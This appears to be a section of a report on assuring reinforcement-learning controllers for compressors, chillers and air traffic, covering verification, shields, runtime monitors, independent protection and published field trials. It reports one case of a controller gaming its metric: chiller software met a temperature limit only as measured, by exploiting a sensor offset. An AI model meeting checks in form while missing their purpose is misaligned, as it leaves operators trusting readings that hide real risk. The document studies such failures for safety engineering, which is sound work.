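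Suppose the auditor asks for a proof that the load is at most 0.30 whenever the pressure is at least 7.9 bar. For the example controller, the verifier returns a counterexample, p = 7.95 and d = 1.0. Running the policy once with these values gives a load of 1, which confirms the counterexample. If the developer replaces the faulty rule with the ordinary formula, the check succeeds.

The repaired policy can still let the tank pass 8 bar. Suppose the consumers stop drawing air when the tank is at 7.95 bar, while the forecast stays at 1.0. The policy sets a load of 0.25 and reduces it as the pressure rises, but the compressor keeps adding air. With the tank and compressor from the earlier examples, the pressure reaches 8.008 bar after 20 seconds.

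To prove something about the pressure, the auditor has to add a model of the plant. Suppose the consumers draw at least 0.012 m³ in each five-second step.

1. At 7.9 bar or more, the compressor delivers at most 0.30 × 0.04 = 0.012 m³ a step, so the pressure cannot rise.
2. Below 7.9 bar, even full load adds at most 0.04 − 0.012 = 0.028 m³ a step. That raises the pressure by at most 0.56%, to no more than 7.944 bar.

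A tank that starts below 7.9 bar therefore never passes 7.944 bar, whatever the forecast. This proof doesn't depend on why the policy chose any load, but it does depend on the consumption, the size of the tank, a compressor that delivers the load it receives, and an accurate sensor. If the sensor reads 0.1 bar too low, the limit on the load starts to apply at a true pressure of 8.0 bar, and by the same calculation the tank could reach 8.045 bar.

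Bloomfield and Rushby's *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) makes the same point about autonomous vehicles, where assurance requires an accurate model of the world. A learned perception system builds that model, and in their view nobody can assure its accuracy. A compressed-air plant is easier to assure because engineers can write the model from the gas law and measure the tank. They still have to justify the minimum air consumption, perhaps with a bleed valve that always releases some air.

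### Shields and runtime monitors

A verifier checks the policy before installation, while a shield checks each action as the plant runs. Rieder and colleagues build their shield from a simplified model of the environment and a formal safety rule. For each state s and action a, they calculate the risk of breaking the rule within the next h steps:

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · risk(s′, h − 1)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and P is the probability of reaching each one. The last term is the risk from that state onwards if the agent then takes the safest available actions. The shield permits any action whose risk is no higher than a threshold that the user sets.

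Suppose the tank is at 7.98 bar and full load would take it over 8 bar in the next step only if the consumers stopped drawing air. If the model assigns this a probability of 0.001, and an idle compressor is safe afterwards, the estimated risk is 0.001, and a shield with a threshold of 0.01 permits full load. If consumers actually stop in one step out of twenty, the true risk is 0.05, and even a correctly built shield permits an action whose risk exceeds its threshold.

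The threshold applies to each decision separately, so small risks also add up. A plant with a 0.001 risk of overpressure on each of 6,300 occasions a year would have about six overpressures in that year.

When every available action exceeds the threshold, Rieder and colleagues' shield permits only the safest one. Once the plant has broken the rule, the shield permits no actions, so other equipment has to bring the plant back into compliance.

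A runtime monitor checks for a stated condition, then raises an alarm or hands control to a simpler controller. It guarantees less than a shield because it may react only after a bad action. For the example controller, a monitor for loads above 0.30 at pressures above 7.9 bar would detect the defect at the first faulty command. That leaves up to 20 seconds for another controller to reduce the load.

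A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs would miss the defect if training had included the faulty corner. One that flags a drop in the critic's estimate would probably miss it too, because the critic in the example rated full load as the better action.

### Protection that doesn't depend on the policy

The policy can be less critical if something simpler limits the harm it can do. Bloomfield and Rushby's *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) argues that assurance tends to concentrate on "safe AI" when it should concentrate on the safe use of AI. In a compressor station, a pressure switch with its own sensor and a separate power cut-off can provide most of the safety. Engineers can test the switch, and they know from long experience how often such switches fail.

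Suppose the switch fails one time in 100. If the control system needs it once in 11 years, the tank passes its limit about once in 1,100 years, which meets the example claim of 1,000 years. The policy affects this claim mainly through how often it needs the switch, which the plant can count in its records, so the regulator doesn't need to know why the policy chose full load each time.

The argument is much weaker if the policy needs the switch often. The policy with the defect was earlier estimated to need it about five times a year, so the same switch would let the tank pass its limit about once in 20 years. To restore the claim, the operator would need either a switch that fails only one time in 5,000 or a policy without the defect. The usual failure probabilities for protective functions also apply only to functions that have to act no more than once a year. IEC 61508 grades functions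 that have to act more often by their dangerous failures per hour.

A protective switch can lose its value if it shares a sensor with the policy. Suppose the policy's pressure sensor starts reading too low once in ten years, and each time the policy overfills the tank. If a separate switch with its own sensor fails one time in 100, an overpressure occurs about once in 1,000 years. If the switch uses the policy's sensor, an overpressure occurs once in ten years.

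Luo and colleagues found a less obvious form of this dependence. The temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor in the common pipe the chiller fed, where a limit of 45°F applied. The software learned to save energy by setting the chiller to 47°F, which brought the pipe reading to 45°F and so met the limit as measured. But if the pipe sensor was the inaccurate one, the water was 2°F too warm, and a safety check based on the same sensor would not have detected this.

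Protection against one hazard may not protect against another, and may even make it worse. The pressure switch prevents overpressure by stopping the compressor. If compressed air holds a safety-critical valve open, low pressure is also a hazard, and stopping the compressor makes it more likely. Training may not have accounted for low pressure, which was also missing from Bezold and colleagues' published reward. The plant would therefore need either separate protection against it, such as a reserve tank, or much stronger evidence about the policy.

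### What deployed controllers relied on

Published accounts of learned controllers in service mostly describe simulators, gradual introduction, limits and existing protection. None of the accounts below reports that a regulator reviewed an explanation of the policy, though a press release might not mention such a review.

At the Fadhili gas plant, Yokogawa trained and evaluated its policies in a simulator, then introduced them in three phases. It connected them to the plant's existing control system to use the safety functions already there. According to *AI agency*, an article in the trade magazine Engineer Live, the plant's interlocks "remained fully intact". Yokogawa claims initial savings of 10–15% in steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gas, and about 5% in electricity. A detailed evaluation was still under way in October 2025. Neither Yokogawa's account nor the article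 mentions an explanation of the policies or gives how often the interlocks had to act.

Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes an earlier case, a policy that controls two valves on a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. At first, operators entered the policy's values by hand. The policy then controlled the valves directly for 35 days in early 2022, and a revised version went into regular service that April. Japan's industry ministry subsidised the trial under an industrial safety programme, but the account mentions no official review of the policy.

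When plant staff were asked whether they had worried about the policy, they pointed to the separate safety instrumentation and the option of returning to normal control. Operators were less relaxed at first, and several phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the policy, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They had no explanation of these movements, which might have helped, but they could switch the policy off. One member of staff now puts the policy's reliability at "100%". Even if no dangerous failures occurred in the first 35 days, that period alone would show only that the rate was below one every 12 days, with 95% confidence.

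Luo and colleagues give far more detail about their cooling trials at a university and a mixed-use commercial building. The software had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 limits on later sensor readings. It could guarantee that it would meet the first set, but could only predict whether it would meet the second. Each building's own control system checked every action and could change it. Control returned automatically to the older rules if the software broke a limit by too much or found no permissible action, and staff could take over at any time.

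Over three months at each site, the software used about 9% and 13% less energy than the existing controller and kept sensor readings within their limits about as often. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the trials as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but notes that they were two field experiments rather than a lasting deployment. The networks retrained every day on new data, so a safety case that depended on the inner workings of one version would have been out of date the next day, but limits and handover rules stay valid until someone changes them.

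Google's earlier system for its data centres relied on similar measures. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, list eight, none of which is an explanation. They include a second check of each action by the local control system, automatic return to a neutral state, and human override. The system was also restricted to a narrower operating range than it could have used, which gave up some savings for safety. Google's own figure for the average saving is about 30%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe their own algorithm as similar to it.

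In the one case with a safety argument built around explanations, the policy is still in simulation. That case, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which manages en route air traffic in the UK. The paper describes a hypothetical supervised trial in which a learned policy recommends turns and changes of altitude, and a human controller decides whether to pass them on to the pilot. It gives inconsistent accounts of the policy's progress, first reporting that the policy has completed an assessment based on the training of human controllers and later raising the question of whether it should take that assessment.

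The top claim is that the policy's behaviour is explainable to the degree that controllers, engineers and regulators need. Four arguments support it:

- an analysis of the reward's components, to show which priorities the policy learned
- tests of whether explanations help controllers or distract them
- monitoring of the policy's confidence and inputs against a tested operating range
- governance, including the authority to stop the trial.

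Only the first two concern explanations, and an explainable policy could still be unsafe. The case study asks whether a policy that performs well should count as safe if its developers can't fully explain it, and warns that explanations may not reveal a reward with the wrong priorities.

This design relies on the human controller for independent protection, but people who only monitor a system gradually lose track of the situation. Reading explanations takes attention away from monitoring, and air traffic controllers have only seconds to make decisions. The scenario includes observers from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, who would have access to the trial's documentation, but the UK has no established procedure for approving a reinforcement-learning policy in live airspace.
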